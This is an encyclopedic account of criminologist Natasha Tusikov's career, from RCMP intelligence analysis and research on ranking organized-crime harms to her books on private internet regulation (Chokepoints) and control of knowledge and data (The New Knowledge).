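# Natasha Tusikov: from criminal intelligence analysis to research on technology regulation at York University

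## Criminal intelligence work and early research on organized crime, to 2012

Natasha Tusikov is a Canadian criminologist who studies how governments and companies regulate people through technology. In her field, regulation covers setting rules, checking whether people follow them and enforcing them, whether a state or a payment company does it. She worked as an intelligence analyst at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's federal police force, before taking a doctorate at the Australian National University. In 2017 she joined York University in Toronto, where she is an associate professor of criminology. Her books include *Chokepoints* (2017), on private regulation of the internet, and *The New Knowledge* (2023), which she wrote with Blayne Haggart of Brock University. She also writes about Canadian technology policy for a general audience.

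Tusikov's first degrees are a BA from the University of British Columbia and an MA from Queen's University in Ontario. Her York University faculty page, *Natasha Tusikov*, lists her job at the RCMP in Ottawa as "strategic criminal intelligence analyst and researcher", but gives no years for the job or either degree. Ingram Academic's author note for *Chokepoints* confirms the job, also without dates. Her publications are therefore the only dated records of this part of her career: a conference paper and a book chapter in 2009, another chapter from about 2011, and a journal article in February 2012. All four address how police should decide which criminal groups most deserve their attention.

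### Strategic intelligence and the RCMP

The RCMP sorts its intelligence work by the decisions it supports, according to the *Special Report on the Federal Policing Mandate* (2023) from NSICOP, the committee of parliamentarians that reviews Canada's security and intelligence agencies. Tactical intelligence helps a particular investigation, for example by identifying suspects such as a drug dealer's supplier. Operational intelligence combines information from several investigations and divisions to identify emerging crime trends. Strategic intelligence covers national and international trends and threats, and senior executives use it to set policies, priorities and plans. They might use it, for example, to decide whether to move investigators from drugs to fraud next year.

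This kind of work depends heavily on what investigators write down and share. NSICOP found that some RCMP units kept operational data on stand-alone systems or personal hard drives that analysts could not access. RCMP officials conceded in 2022 that the force "does not have a culture of intelligence" and often treats intelligence as direct help for front-line officers. These findings came a decade after Tusikov's police writing, but she had already described a similar attitude.

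Much of Canada's strategic work on organized crime runs through a separate body, Criminal Intelligence Service Canada (CISC), which has connected municipal, provincial and federal police intelligence since 1970. Criminal Intelligence Service Canada (2004) described a Central Bureau in Ottawa that gathered information from nine independent provincial bureaus. An executive committee of 22 law enforcement leaders, chaired by the RCMP's commissioner, set the national intelligence priorities. The RCMP gave the Central Bureau money and administrative support, and RCMP employees worked there beside people on loan from other police forces and government agencies. The biographical notes on Tusikov place her at the RCMP and do not mention CISC, though the overlap between the two makes it easy to assume that an RCMP analyst in Ottawa who wrote about organized crime worked for CISC.

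### Threat, risk and harm

In February 2009 Tusikov presented an unpublished 18-page paper, *Developing Harm Analysis to Rank Organized Crime Networks*, at the annual conference of the International Studies Association. She defined harm as the type and level of adverse consequences that result from organized crime's activities, whether or not the criminals intended them. Under this definition, a bystander's injury in a gang shooting counts as harm even though it gained the gang nothing. She also compared Canadian thinking with similar efforts in Britain and Australia, and discussed the practical and theoretical difficulties of ranking harms.

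Tusikov's chapter with Robert Fahlman followed in June 2009, in the second edition of Ratcliffe's textbook for analysts, *Strategic Thinking in Criminal Intelligence*. The bookseller Irwin Law lists the chapter as "Threat and risk assessments", the title that other scholars cite, while another bookseller lists it as "Risk and threat assessment: New approaches". The longer title may come from an earlier version, since the textbook first came out in January 2004, but the citations are to the 2009 text. *Local policing and transnational organized crime* (2011) cites both of Tusikov's 2009 pieces.

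Jerry Ratcliffe, the textbook's editor and a criminologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, later quoted the chapter's definitions in *Towards an Index for Harm-Focused Policing* (2014). Harm is the "negative consequence from an adverse event", and risk combines the probability of such an event with the extent and severity of its impact. A threat assessment is narrower and covers the nature and size of a particular danger, which in police practice has largely meant what a criminal group is capable of doing. A well-organized smuggling ring with corrupt contacts in a port is a serious threat on those grounds alone. To judge the risk, an analyst must also estimate how likely the ring is to act and how much damage would follow.

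### "The Godfather Is Dead"

Tusikov set out her views on organized crime in these years most fully in *The Godfather Is Dead*, a chapter she wrote in about 2011. CISAN, the North American research centre at Mexico's national university, published it in a volume that also has a chapter on digital copyright by Blayne Haggart, her later co-author. Tusikov argued that police rarely write down how they define organized crime, even for themselves. Officers may dismiss such exercises as too "academic", but they still work from assumptions, which she traced to two old models that became prominent in the United States in the 1950s.

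One model sorts criminals by ethnicity. CISC's national priorities for 2004, for example, included "Asian-based", "Eastern European-based" and "Traditional (Italian-based)" groups. Tusikov objected that many networks are ethnically mixed, that police had no common definition of labels such as "Asian", and that a mistake about one person's origins could put a whole group in the wrong category. The scheme also drew attention away from criminals born in Canada and encouraged the public to think of crime as something foreigners bring. She did see a limited place for culture in intelligence work, since investigators need to know if, say, every member of a network speaks Russian on the phone to defeat wiretaps. She noted that CISC had dropped its ethnic groupings in 2006, but she still found some resistance to change in Canadian policing.

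In the other model, a criminal group is like an army or a corporation, with a boss who passes orders down a chain of command. Arresting the boss should then break up the group, but Tusikov pointed out that many networks survive the prosecution of their leaders, and that most Canadian groups were loose, competitive and lacked clear authority. Her Canadian evidence came from CISC's annual reports for 2005 to 2009, so it leaves out anything police missed when they collected the information, a problem she raised herself about police scoring.

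Tusikov proposed a hybrid to replace both models. Analysts would study criminals as small, shifting networks, along with the legal and illegal markets in which those networks do business. They would scan whole economic sectors, such as illicit drugs or telecommunications, for conditions that help or hinder organized crime. In a legal industry, they would not assume that criminals were present, because a sector can attract criminals without being vulnerable to them. They would also look for people in legitimate business who make crime easier, knowingly or not. Tusikov set out the design for such an assessment in the chapter but did not test it on data there.

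Canadian police surveyed criminal organizations every year, and Tusikov reported totals of 800 in 2006, about 950 in 2007, about 900 in 2008 and about 750 in 2009. She warned that the changes might come from the criminal market, police disruption or merely different habits of collecting intelligence. To compare the groups, analysts used Sleipnir, a technique developed by the RCMP that lists criminal attributes in order of importance. An analyst scores a group on each attribute and adds up the scores. The total, with a written account, indicates how threatening the group is.

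Tusikov saw a bias in Sleipnir's total scores. Groups generally score higher when police know more about them, and police know most about the groups they have always watched, such as drug traffickers, street gangs and outlaw motorcycle gangs. The scores can therefore justify watching the same groups even more. Sleipnir also could not measure harm. Tusikov gave the example of an unsophisticated network whose indiscriminate violence endangers the public, which would get a low threat score but calls for intense and fairly brief police action. A capable fraud network that takes money from thousands of victims also does great harm, but it poses a long-term economic risk and may need a different response. A score for capability alone does little to help a police chief choose between them.

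Canadian agencies have continued to rank organized crime groups by threat. Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2017) still described Sleipnir as one of the standardized methods for assessing groups. According to Criminal Intelligence Service Canada's *2025 Public Report on Organized Crime in Canada* (2026), the CISC network rated the threat posed by 493 groups in its 2025 assessment and judged eight to be national high-level threats.

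### The 2012 article on measuring harm

Sleipnir left out harm. *Measuring organised crime-related harms* (Tusikov, 2012), published in *Crime, Law and Social Change* in February 2012, examined how police elsewhere had tried to measure it. The Australian National University lists the article among its research output, which suggests that Tusikov had moved there by then but does not show when she left the RCMP.

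She compared five policing methods, one from Australia, one from the Netherlands and three from the United Kingdom. For each, she examined how police understood harm, measured it and used the results to set priorities. Outsiders had seldom been able to study such methods because police forces often keep them, and the assessments they produce, confidential. She found that the methods generally defined their main concepts poorly and were also flawed in how they turned those concepts into measurements.

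These faults make each other worse. If a method does not specify whether harm includes fear in a neighbourhood, or the sales that a legitimate shop loses to smugglers, two analysts can follow the instructions and still score the same gang differently. Even if they agree on the scores, the ranking can depend on how they combine them. In an example invented for illustration, not taken from Tusikov, group A scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for harm, and group B scores 3 and 2. Adding the scores puts A first, by 6 to 5, while multiplying them puts B first, by 6 to 5. Either procedure could be described as combining probability with impact. The ranking also depends on the spacing of the scale. If the analysts decide that B's level of harm deserves 4 points instead of 2, B comes first even by addition, 7 to 6, although neither group has changed.

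Choices like these also leave room for politics. Someone who wants a certain group at the top of the list can choose a calculation that puts it there, and the result will still look like neutral analysis. Tusikov asked whether anyone can measure the harms of organized crime empirically and, if so, whether police can do it in a way that gives them useful information and limits undue political interference. She raised these as open questions, and her review of five methods could not have shown that every possible method must fail.

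In 2010, Peter Johnston, Stephen Schneider and colleagues studied whether Canada could build an index of organized crime harm. According to Public Safety Canada's summary, *Creating an OC Harm Index*, the country lacked the data to measure harm reliably. The only national source of police-recorded crime underestimated the true amount and did not separate offences by organized groups from the rest. A full index would be very costly, and police agencies might be reluctant to share their data. Because so much information was missing, better definitions alone would not have solved the problem. The researchers still thought that studies of harm could contribute to criminal justice policy.

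### Later attempts at measurement

A year after Tusikov's article, Victoria Greenfield of the RAND Corporation and Letizia Paoli of the University of Leuven set out a more systematic procedure in *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes* (2013), which cites her article in its account of police interest in harm. The analyst starts with a "business model" of a criminal activity, a step-by-step description of how it typically works, and uses it to identify possible harms. The analyst sorts these by who bears them (individuals, private organizations, government bodies or the environment). The harms may be damage to functioning (which for a person includes physical and psychological injury), material interests, reputation or privacy. The analyst then rates each harm's severity and frequency and uses a matrix to turn the ratings into priorities. Greenfield and Paoli tested the framework in Belgium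 on cocaine trafficking, human trafficking, VAT fraud, and tobacco smuggling and counterfeiting.

This does much to answer the complaint about vague concepts, because an analyst has to specify who is harmed and what type of harm they suffer. Greenfield and Paoli also leave out the cost of law enforcement, because the crimes police already spend most on would otherwise look the most harmful and attract still more spending. This exclusion avoids a bias much like the one Tusikov found in Sleipnir. They are less able to take politics out of the assessment, and do not claim to. They speak of "possible" harms and mostly let policy-makers decide which consequences count as harmful and whether offenders count among the victims. They also accept that some harms cannot be quantified or compared on a common scale. Their procedure still involves political judgement, but makes it easier to see where someone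 has exercised it.

Ratcliffe tried to remove the weighting from police control. For his 2014 index, he multiplied each recorded crime in Philadelphia by the gravity score that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission assigns to the offence, such as 14 for murder and 2 for a theft of between $50 and $200. From 2004 to 2013, the yearly totals for the most serious crime categories closely followed the number of homicides, with a correlation of 0.916. Police could not adjust the weights to suit themselves, which meets part of Tusikov's concern about interference. But the index counts only recorded incidents, and Ratcliffe acknowledged that drug traffickers and organized crime groups avoid police attention, so it would miss much of the harm that Tusikov wanted analysts to rank.

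## Doctoral research in Australia and the book Chokepoints, to 2017

Tusikov completed her doctorate at the Australian National University in Canberra in 2014. By then she had moved from studying how police rank criminal groups to studying how private companies police online sellers. The university's record of her thesis, *Chokepoints* (2014), lists Peter Drahos as her supervisor and the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet) as her department, but gives no discipline. The author note for her later book calls the degree a PhD in sociology, while Tusikov told York University (2020) in an interview that criminology was her "home discipline".

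Researchers at RegNet, which later became the School of Regulation and Global Governance, study regulation by companies and voluntary groups as well as by states. Their work extends well beyond the internet. The annual report from RegNet (2025) mentions work on cybercrime, organized crime and restorative justice, in which offenders and victims meet to repair harm.

Drahos is a law professor known for his critical work on intellectual property, which includes copyright, patents and trademarks. Tusikov said in the interview that he taught her always to ask who benefits, and that he stressed research that is useful for policy. She also recommended *Information Feudalism* (2002), by Drahos and John Braithwaite. She valued its history of how industry persuaded people to think of intellectual property as a trade issue.

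Between her PhD and her arrival at York in 2017, Tusikov was a postdoctoral research fellow at the Baldy Center for Law and Social Policy at the State University of New York in Buffalo, according to York's profile. The profile gives no dates for the fellowship.

### The thesis on "voluntary" agreements

The thesis is about counterfeit goods, such as shoes that carry the Nike "swoosh" without Nike's permission. Between 2010 and 2013, small groups of multinational companies and officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission negotiated agreements for dealing with websites that sold such goods. Tusikov examined eight of these agreements, covering advertising, domain names, marketplaces, payments and search. Under the agreements, firms such as Google and PayPal acted against the websites on behalf of the trademark owners. She found that major American internet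 firms had never before adopted agreements of this kind.

The agreements had no legal force, and officials described them as voluntary. Tusikov called that word a "deliberate misnomer", because officials working with the rights holders had pressured the firms to sign, to varying degrees. In the book that followed, she reported that governments had threatened the firms with legislation and legal action. Payment companies in Britain dropped their initial reluctance after the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges, according to Bannerman (2019), in *Book Review*.

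Tusikov attributed the agreements only partly to coercion. She accepted that internet firms and rights holders shared some financial and reputational interests, and that the firms did not entirely oppose stronger enforcement. The firms also wanted a say in rules that mattered to them, such as those on collecting and storing users' data. But the agreements required more of them than the law did, and they had largely resisted the rights holders' demands until governments became involved. Her argument that "voluntary" is a misnomer depends on this sequence, because it suggests the firms were not free to refuse, even if they had their own reasons to sign.

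Tusikov concluded that the arrangement benefits rights holders and the US government, which she called its principal architect. The United States is home to many successful owners of intellectual property, so it has an economic interest in protecting them. She also identified a national security interest in the personal and commercial data that firms such as Google and Yahoo collect. An agreement about counterfeits serves the economic interest more directly, since fewer fake shoes may mean more sales of real ones, while closing a shoe seller's payment account does not give an intelligence agency anybody's data. Tusikov connected the two interests through the firms, whose global reach makes them useful to a government for both enforcement and surveillance.

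Tusikov also concluded that if large companies can decide which online services get payments, advertising and search traffic, they can influence which new technologies succeed, sometimes before any court or legislature has considered whether those technologies are lawful.

### From the thesis to the book

The University of California Press published *Chokepoints: Global Private Regulation on the Internet* in November 2016, with a 2017 copyright date. Ingram Academic gives the publication day as 22 November. Biographies and citations therefore use both years. Tusikov has used both herself, and York dates the book 2017 on her faculty profile but 2016 on a department page.

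*Chokepoints* covers copyright as well as trademarks, and it opens with a political defeat for rights holders. In 2011 and early 2012, the US Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and a similar Senate bill, the Protect Intellectual Property Act. Tusikov writes that the bills would have let rights holders seek court orders requiring payment providers and advertising firms to stop serving the websites named. In the second chapter, "Internet Firms as Global Regulators", she discusses four such bills and finds a change of strategy in them. Earlier enforcement had concentrated on removing particular content, such as an advertisement for a fake watch, while the newer approach was to disable the whole website.

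Critics warned that the bills would spread American enforcement worldwide and could silence lawful websites. On 18 January 2012, Google, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of smaller sites blacked out some or all of their pages in protest. Ten million people signed petitions, and Congress withdrew the bills two days later. Tusikov's central claim is that some of the toughest provisions survived in "handshake" agreements that officials, rights holders and internet firms were negotiating in private.

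Tusikov's dates suggest that officials and rights holders were pursuing legislation and private agreements at the same time. The agreements she studied began in 2010, and the US government was already pressing payment companies in 2011, before SOPA collapsed. The protest in January 2012 stopped only the legislation. Summaries of the book tend to present the agreements instead as revenge by the losers of January 2012, who turned to secret deals. Kumar (2019), in *Book Review*, for example, describes governments turning to the internet firms after the legislation failed.

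Tusikov interviewed 90 people. Bannerman describes them as government officials, corporate representatives and members of civil society groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, although York University's summary of *Chokepoints* leaves out Canada. The negotiations took place in private, so interviews were one of the few ways to learn about them. Their obvious weakness is that participants had reputations to protect, which gave officials reason to say that a company had volunteered and companies reason to tell their customers that they had no choice.

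### Revenue, access and marketplace chokepoints

An intermediary is a firm whose services others need to operate online. Tusikov calls the largest ones, such as Google, eBay and PayPal, "macrointermediaries", because they have global platforms, large market shares and existing systems for detecting fraud or spam. Those systems can be adapted for other purposes, so a company that already watches for stolen credit cards has much of what it needs to watch for sellers of fake handbags.

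A chokepoint is a service through which such a firm can cut off a website's money, visitors or sales. At revenue chokepoints, Visa, MasterCard and PayPal can stop processing a site's payments, and the advertising businesses of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft can stop placing advertisements on it. According to Bannerman, the advertising agreements used blacklists that industry had compiled, and listed sites could no longer carry advertisements from the major networks.

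Access chokepoints make a website harder to find or reach. Companies that register domain names, such as GoDaddy, control the addresses people use to visit a site, and search engines control whether people come across it. Rights holders wanted search engines to rank infringing sites lower, promote certified sites and remove some sites when a court ordered it. Google resisted interference with its results but made significant concessions. It began to demote infringing sites, simplified its process for removal requests and, in 2011 and 2012, stopped its autocomplete feature from suggesting terms associated with piracy.

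Marketplaces pose a different problem because most activity on them may be legal. The book's fifth chapter, *Marketplace Chokepoints*, covers two agreements that had attracted little attention. In one, eBay agreed at the European Commission's request to work with rights holders across the European Economic Area. In the other, Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, overhauled its enforcement at the direction of the US government and American rights holders. Both marketplaces used automated programs to find suspect listings, and rights holders often hired brand-protection companies to look for more. Programs and marketplace employees cannot always tell fakes from genuine goods, so lawful sellers can lose their listings too.

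### How a seller loses payment service

The payment agreements show most clearly how this kind of enforcement works. In an invented example that follows the process Tusikov describes, a shoe company finds a website selling what it believes are counterfeits of its shoes and complains to the payment provider that handles the site's sales. The provider considers the complaint under its own rules and closes the site's account. The website stays online, but its customers can no longer pay in the usual way. As Tusikov notes in the book's third chapter, *Revenue Chokepoints*, the owner may have trouble finding another provider because Visa, MasterCard and PayPal control so much of the market.

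Under the private agreements, no court ruled at any stage. Tusikov describes SOPA as providing for court orders, so on this point the agreements gave an accused seller less protection than the bill, which millions of people had protested against.

Now suppose the shoes were genuine surplus stock that the seller had bought and was offering at a discount. The seller loses income immediately because of an accusation from a company that might prefer not to compete with discounted shoes. The seller can ask the provider to reconsider, but Tusikov found that in private regulation generally, companies may act on suspicion without proof, and their appeals processes may be inadequate or hard to navigate. There is also no court order to challenge. A small retailer could run out of money while it argued its case, though a large one might survive.

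Payment companies had done similar work before against other targets. Bannerman's account of the book lists British and American initiatives against child pornography, from 1996 and 2006, and a 2005 agreement on illegal tobacco sales. Payment and domain companies also cut off WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, and Tusikov treated this as the start of a new phase in internet regulation. Counterfeiting is harder for a payment company to judge than most of these, because the people best able to identify a fake shoe often work for the company that made the complaint.

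Tusikov objects mainly to the procedure. Neither Bannerman's review nor Tusikov's general chapter on private regulation gives a rate of wrongful terminations. A provider could in principle make few mistakes without a judge, but outsiders cannot check this while the criteria and decisions stay private.

### How far states stand behind private rules

In 2017 Tusikov placed the agreements in a wider setting in *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes*, her chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, a collection edited by Drahos. The chapter concerns companies, charities and other private bodies that make or enforce rules across national borders. It draws on "regulatory capitalism", an idea associated with Braithwaite and the political scientist David Levi-Faur, in which the state "steers" by setting the direction and leaves much of the "rowing" to others. How much the state steers varies widely.

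Apple's supplier program involves the state very little. Apple writes labour and environmental standards into its contracts, outside auditors check the factories, and a supplier that fails can lose Apple's business. Pressure for better standards came mainly from campaign groups and customers. The state still has a background role, because Apple relies on courts to uphold its contracts.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, has closer government ties. It compiles a list of websites suspected of carrying child pornography, and its member internet firms block them. The UK government strongly supports it, but Tusikov attributes much of its influence to moral authority, since few companies would want to explain a refusal to join. The Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body, is similarly close to the US government and has long influenced copyright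 policy. It calls unauthorized downloading "theft", which makes a severe response seem natural.

Tusikov put the agreements on counterfeit and copyright-infringing goods at the coercive end of this range. She classed them as "a form of enforced regulation" because American and British officials had warned internet firms to expect legislation or legal action if they did not sign. She did not treat all private regulation as disguised government policy, so a researcher has to find out who put pressure on whom in each arrangement.

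Private agreements also benefit governments, which can get around a failed or controversial bill and achieve much the same result while stressing that industry is in charge. Tusikov developed this point in another 2017 chapter, *Revenue Chokepoints: Global Regulation by Payment Intermediaries*, for a working group of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. The chapter appeared in *Platform Regulations* (Belli and Zingales, 2017), whose editors summarize her view that governments talk about companies' voluntary action in order to distance themselves from problematic practices.

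### The case for private enforcement and Tusikov's answer

Tusikov set out a serious practical case for such agreements in her chapter for Drahos's collection. A website's owner may be in one country, its computers in another and its customers in twenty more. A payment company with global operations can act everywhere at once, while enforcement through each country's officials and laws would take much more time and effort. Companies may also be cheaper and more efficient regulators than government agencies, and they know their own technology better. They can amend an informal agreement when sellers change their methods, without waiting for a new law or treaty. Private rules can fill gaps between national laws, and campaigners can sometimes use a company's fear of scandal to win improvements that governments have not delivered.

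Tusikov did not deny these advantages, but she argued that the same flexibility can get in the way of due process, the fair procedure people can expect before they are penalized. Much of the time saved would have gone to hearing the other side in court. The Internet Watch Foundation's list illustrates the problem, even though almost everyone supports its aim. Blacklists sometimes block lawful material, and the foundation did not let outsiders examine its criteria or the listed sites. Some private regulators publish annual reports, but Tusikov thought these were often little more than public relations and lacked the detail needed to judge performance.

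The reach across borders is also a problem because companies and officials in North America and Europe mostly write the rules, which then apply to people elsewhere who may never have heard of them. A trader on Taobao with no vote in American elections could lose a listing under a policy that American officials had helped to shape. The trader's own government may have little influence over the policy either.

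In the book, Tusikov proposed two main remedies. The first was much more openness about how companies and governments make these agreements, what they cover and how they operate. The second was stronger laws on digital rights, including privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Openness would help researchers and legislators, but to get the account back, the shoe seller would also need an enforceable right to see the evidence and to appeal. Tusikov came closer to this in her chapter for the Internet Governance Forum group, where she concluded that enforcement by intermediaries must take place within an appropriate regulatory framework.

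### Reviews

Reviewers received the book warmly. Sara Bannerman, a communications scholar at McMaster University in Ontario, called it "painstakingly-researched" and an important contribution to understanding how the internet is regulated. She did not dispute its main findings and, if anything, went further than Tusikov, describing the victory over SOPA as pyrrhic and writing that eight private agreements "now regulate the internet". The eight agreements in the thesis dealt only with counterfeit goods, though Tusikov thought governments and companies would use the same methods against other problems.

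Kumar, who worked at an Indian petroleum company, reviewed the book for *International Criminal Justice Review* and credited Tusikov with bursting the "bubble" of belief that nobody rules the internet. *Follow the Money & Stop the Flows* (Dommann, 2017), published in the German journal *Soziopolis*, presented the book in its subtitle as a criticism of "law beyond the law". The publisher's page for *Chokepoints* also carries endorsements from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword and from Susan Sell, who has written on corporate influence over intellectual property law. The publisher chose both endorsements to sell the book, and Sell was hardly a neutral reader, since Tusikov cites her work on the SOPA protest in the opening chapter.

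## York University, smart cities and the jointly written books, 2017 to 2023

Tusikov joined the criminology program in York University's Department of Social Science in 2017. By 2023 she was an associate professor, according to the author note in *The New Knowledge* (Haggart and Tusikov, 2023).

In a 2020 interview with York University, Tusikov said that criminologists had under-studied how internet platforms regulate counterfeit goods and copyright infringement. Platforms do part of the work of police and courts when they look for offenders, judge complaints and impose penalties. A researcher who counts only arrests and trials would miss cases in which a payment platform closes a seller's account without either.

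One project from 2017 extended the research in *Chokepoints* to privacy. With funding from Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, Tusikov asked what information internet and payment companies share about Canadians under their informal agreements with trademark and copyright owners. According to her York University profile, she also asked which laws and policies cover that sharing, and how far the companies comply with them.

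### Payment bans and disabled devices

In 2019 the journal *Surveillance & Society* published Tusikov's article "Defunding Hate: PayPal's Regulation of Hate Groups". Unlike the counterfeit sellers in *Chokepoints*, a hate group has not infringed anyone's trademark, and in a country with strong protection for speech it may have broken no law. PayPal therefore has to rely on its own terms of service and decide for itself which groups count as hateful.

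In their later book, Haggart and Tusikov argue that people can choose which rules govern speech and who makes them, but can't choose to have no rules. Even a website with few restrictions may let users harass members of a minority until they stop posting, which also limits speech. This leaves open whether a payment company should make the rules. Tusikov's 2021 chapter "Censoring Sex" is about how payment platforms regulate sexual expression. A company that can defund a hate group can also cut off lawful sexual material, so even people who welcome a ban on the hate group may have reason to worry about that power.

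Tusikov's other main subject in 2019 was the internet of things, meaning physical goods that contain software and connect to the internet. She published an article on "bricking" in *Internet Policy Review* and a book chapter on "precarious ownership". She calls the wider problem post-purchase control, meaning the power a maker keeps over a product after selling it, through the product's software. Bricking is the extreme form, in which the maker sends out software that impairs the product, or stops providing the updates it needs, and may leave it as useless as a brick.

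Such control can help the owner. Haggart and Tusikov recount that after some Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire or exploded in 2016, Samsung recalled the phones and then sent an update to disable those still in use. A year later Tesla extended the range of its cars in Florida so that drivers could escape Hurricane Irma, but the extra range expired after several weeks unless the driver paid for it.

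Google's Nest company had no such safety reason in 2016, when it disabled its Revolv hubs, which still worked and let people control their lights and garage doors. Nest offered refunds but did not get the owners' consent. Insteon, another smart-home company, disappeared in April 2022, and its customers' automatic schedules stopped working because they depended on its servers. Some customers could hope to switch to another system only because outsiders had worked out how Insteon's devices communicated. Nobody at Insteon had to decide to brick anything, so a ban on deliberate bricking would not have protected these customers.

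### The Toronto smart city

A city that buys connected equipment runs the same risk on a larger scale. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, the agency that develops the city's waterfront, chose Sidewalk Labs, which Google had created in 2015, to help design a "smart" neighbourhood at Quayside, a 12-acre industrial site. The plans included self-driving cars, heated sidewalks, robots to carry garbage through tunnels, and sensors to monitor everything from air quality to overflowing bins. Haggart and Tusikov watched the first town hall online on 1 November and heard little about who would control the data or the rights to the technology.

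Tusikov led a research project on these issues, "Governing Knowledge and Data in Smart Cities". The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding agency, supported it with a grant that York University dates from 2019 to 2022. Her partners were Haggart and Nicole Goodman of Brock University and Zachary Spicer of the University of Western Ontario. Using Quayside as their case study, they set out to ask:

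- how the people involved understood the role of knowledge in producing, using and controlling data
- who made the rules for collecting, using and owning data
- how control of data affected public policy and the work of regulators
- what the rules meant for access to information, democratic decisions and social inclusion.

The public bodies were poorly prepared for such questions. Ontario's auditor general reported in 2018 that Waterfront Toronto had limited experience with digital data infrastructure and that the province lacked the capacity to evaluate the project. Kristina Verner, a vice-president at the agency, told the researchers in 2022 that it had not been ready for how fast "the tsunami of everything hit us". Sidewalk Labs tried to reassure the public by proposing a data trust, which would approve and oversee all data collection in the area. Sean McDonald, an expert on such trusts,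 objected that the company had described the trust's structure too vaguely for anyone to judge whether it would protect privacy.

Sidewalk Labs abandoned Quayside in May 2020, citing the uncertainty of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov think activists, who had rallied under the hashtag #BlockSidewalk, slowed the approval process and drew attention to the plan's flaws. But they attribute the withdrawal itself to changing priorities at Google and the company's failure to secure land beyond the original 12 acres.

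Construction had not started, so Toronto never had to run a neighbourhood whose supplier had left, and that danger remains hypothetical in their account. Their closest real example is a failed network upgrade at the telecommunications company Rogers in July 2022, which crashed much of Canada's online payment system for a day and kept many people from reaching emergency services.

In 2020, Tusikov published "Privatized Policymaking in Toronto's Proposed Smart City", a chapter on the Toronto plan. She is also a co-applicant on research comparing smart-city projects in Toronto, Calgary, Stockholm, Barcelona, Singapore, Taipei and Seoul, for which she studies Toronto.

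### Collaborators and edited volumes

Haggart, her most frequent co-author, is a political scientist. Before his academic career, he worked as a reporter and as an economist for the Canadian Parliament's research service, and he did research at RegNet soon after his PhD. His first book, *Copyfight* (2014), is about the politics of digital copyright reform, so he had studied how intellectual property law is made, while Tusikov studied the companies that enforce it.

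They edited *Information, Technology and Control in a Changing World* (2019) with Kathryn Henne, who has worked at the University of Waterloo and at RegNet and has written on governments' use of surveillance. The book came out of a workshop, and the editors wanted to test whether the ideas of Susan Strange, a British political economist, could help explain who controls knowledge and how. All three wrote the introduction and conclusion together, and Tusikov contributed her chapter on precarious ownership.

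Jan Aart Scholte, a scholar of global governance, recruited Haggart and Tusikov to a research centre at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany for 2018 and 2019. The three then edited *Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021), on how states and private bodies govern the internet and data. Its subtitle is *Return of the State?*, and Tusikov's earlier research on the official pressure behind private agreements gives some reason to question the word "return", since the state had hardly withdrawn in some areas.

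### *The New Knowledge* and Strange's idea of power

In *The New Knowledge*, Haggart and Tusikov argue that control over knowledge, especially data and intellectual property, has become one of the main ways to exercise economic and political power. They give the example of a company that once made its money by selling sensors for tractors, but may now earn more by almost giving the sensors away and selling access to the data.

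The theory comes largely from Strange. She distinguished relational power, such as a bank robber's power to make a teller hand over money, from structural power, the ability to set the conditions under which others act. She identified four main sources of structural power: security, production, finance and knowledge. The knowledge structure is the power to decide what knowledge is produced, who controls it and what counts as legitimate. When a city treats a technology company as an authority on urban planning, the company gains some of this power before it builds anything.

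Strange did not think that any of the four always mattered most. Haggart and Tusikov use General Motors to illustrate how the balance can change. In 2004 the carmaker got 66 percent of its profits from its financing business, a sign of how important finance had become. In 2017 it monitored the radio habits of about 90,000 drivers in Los Angeles and Chicago for three months to see whether the data might be worth something to advertisers. The radio study is weaker evidence than the finance figure, because General Motors was exploring a possible source of income, whereas it already profited from lending.

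Their history of the knowledge economy starts in the 1970s, when pharmaceutical and other firms that relied on patents began lobbying the United States to put intellectual property into its trade policy. The lobbying led in 1995 to TRIPS, a World Trade Organization agreement that set enforceable minimum standards for intellectual property. The other two turning points they identify are the commercialization of the internet in the 1990s and the US government's embrace of mass surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

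According to the book, countries have responded in two main ways. Those that already own valuable knowledge, above all the United States, favour strong intellectual property rights and the free flow of data across borders. Haggart and Tusikov call this "knowledge feudalism", because everyone else has to pay the owners. Countries that are behind tend to practise "digital economic nationalism", using public money and rules to build up their own firms. Haggart and Tusikov consider this reasonable, although it still treats knowledge as something to own and sell.

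### The eight principles

The first chapter sets out eight principles about knowledge, which in shortened form are:

1. Information is whatever exists, observed or not, and knowledge is people's interpretation of it. A heart beats anyway, but a heart rate is knowledge.
2. Rules and norms always govern knowledge, from copyright law to good manners at dinner.
3. These rules always favour some groups and outcomes over others.
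4. New knowledge builds on old, so those who control it now can influence what others create later.
5. A society's politics, economy and values shape the knowledge it produces.
6. In a market society, knowledge is a "fictitious commodity", which people buy and sell although it was not created for sale.
7. Knowledge is intangible, so a company can move its value to a low-tax country without shipping anything.
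8. A society that depends on exploiting knowledge needs constant surveillance, both to collect data and to catch people who infringe intellectual property rights.

Hip-hop shows how the second and third principles work. In the late 1980s, groups such as Public Enemy built songs from dozens of short samples of other records. Changes in copyright law then made such sampling extremely expensive. Musicians kept making hip-hop, but they used fewer samples, disguised them or played more live music. Asking only whether the law reduced creativity would miss this change. Haggart and Tusikov conclude that the useful question about a copyright rule is what kind of work it encourages and who loses by it.

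The eighth principle sounds more absolute than the rest of the book. Elsewhere, the authors say that law can restrain surveillance, as it limits working hours, and that a government could, for instance, turn some platforms into public utilities, which would have less reason to watch their users. The principle is more convincing as a description of a strong pressure than of something unavoidable.

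### Faith in data

If knowledge is always an interpretation, then so is data, because somebody has to decide what to measure and how. Haggart and Tusikov therefore criticize "dataism", a term from the media scholar José van Dijck for the belief that data is a neutral picture of reality and the highest form of knowledge. In 2015, for example, Amazon found that its experimental hiring software was marking down women's applications. The company had trained it on past applications, which came disproportionately from men. Amazon corrected for this but could not be sure the software would not discriminate in other ways, and eventually dropped it.

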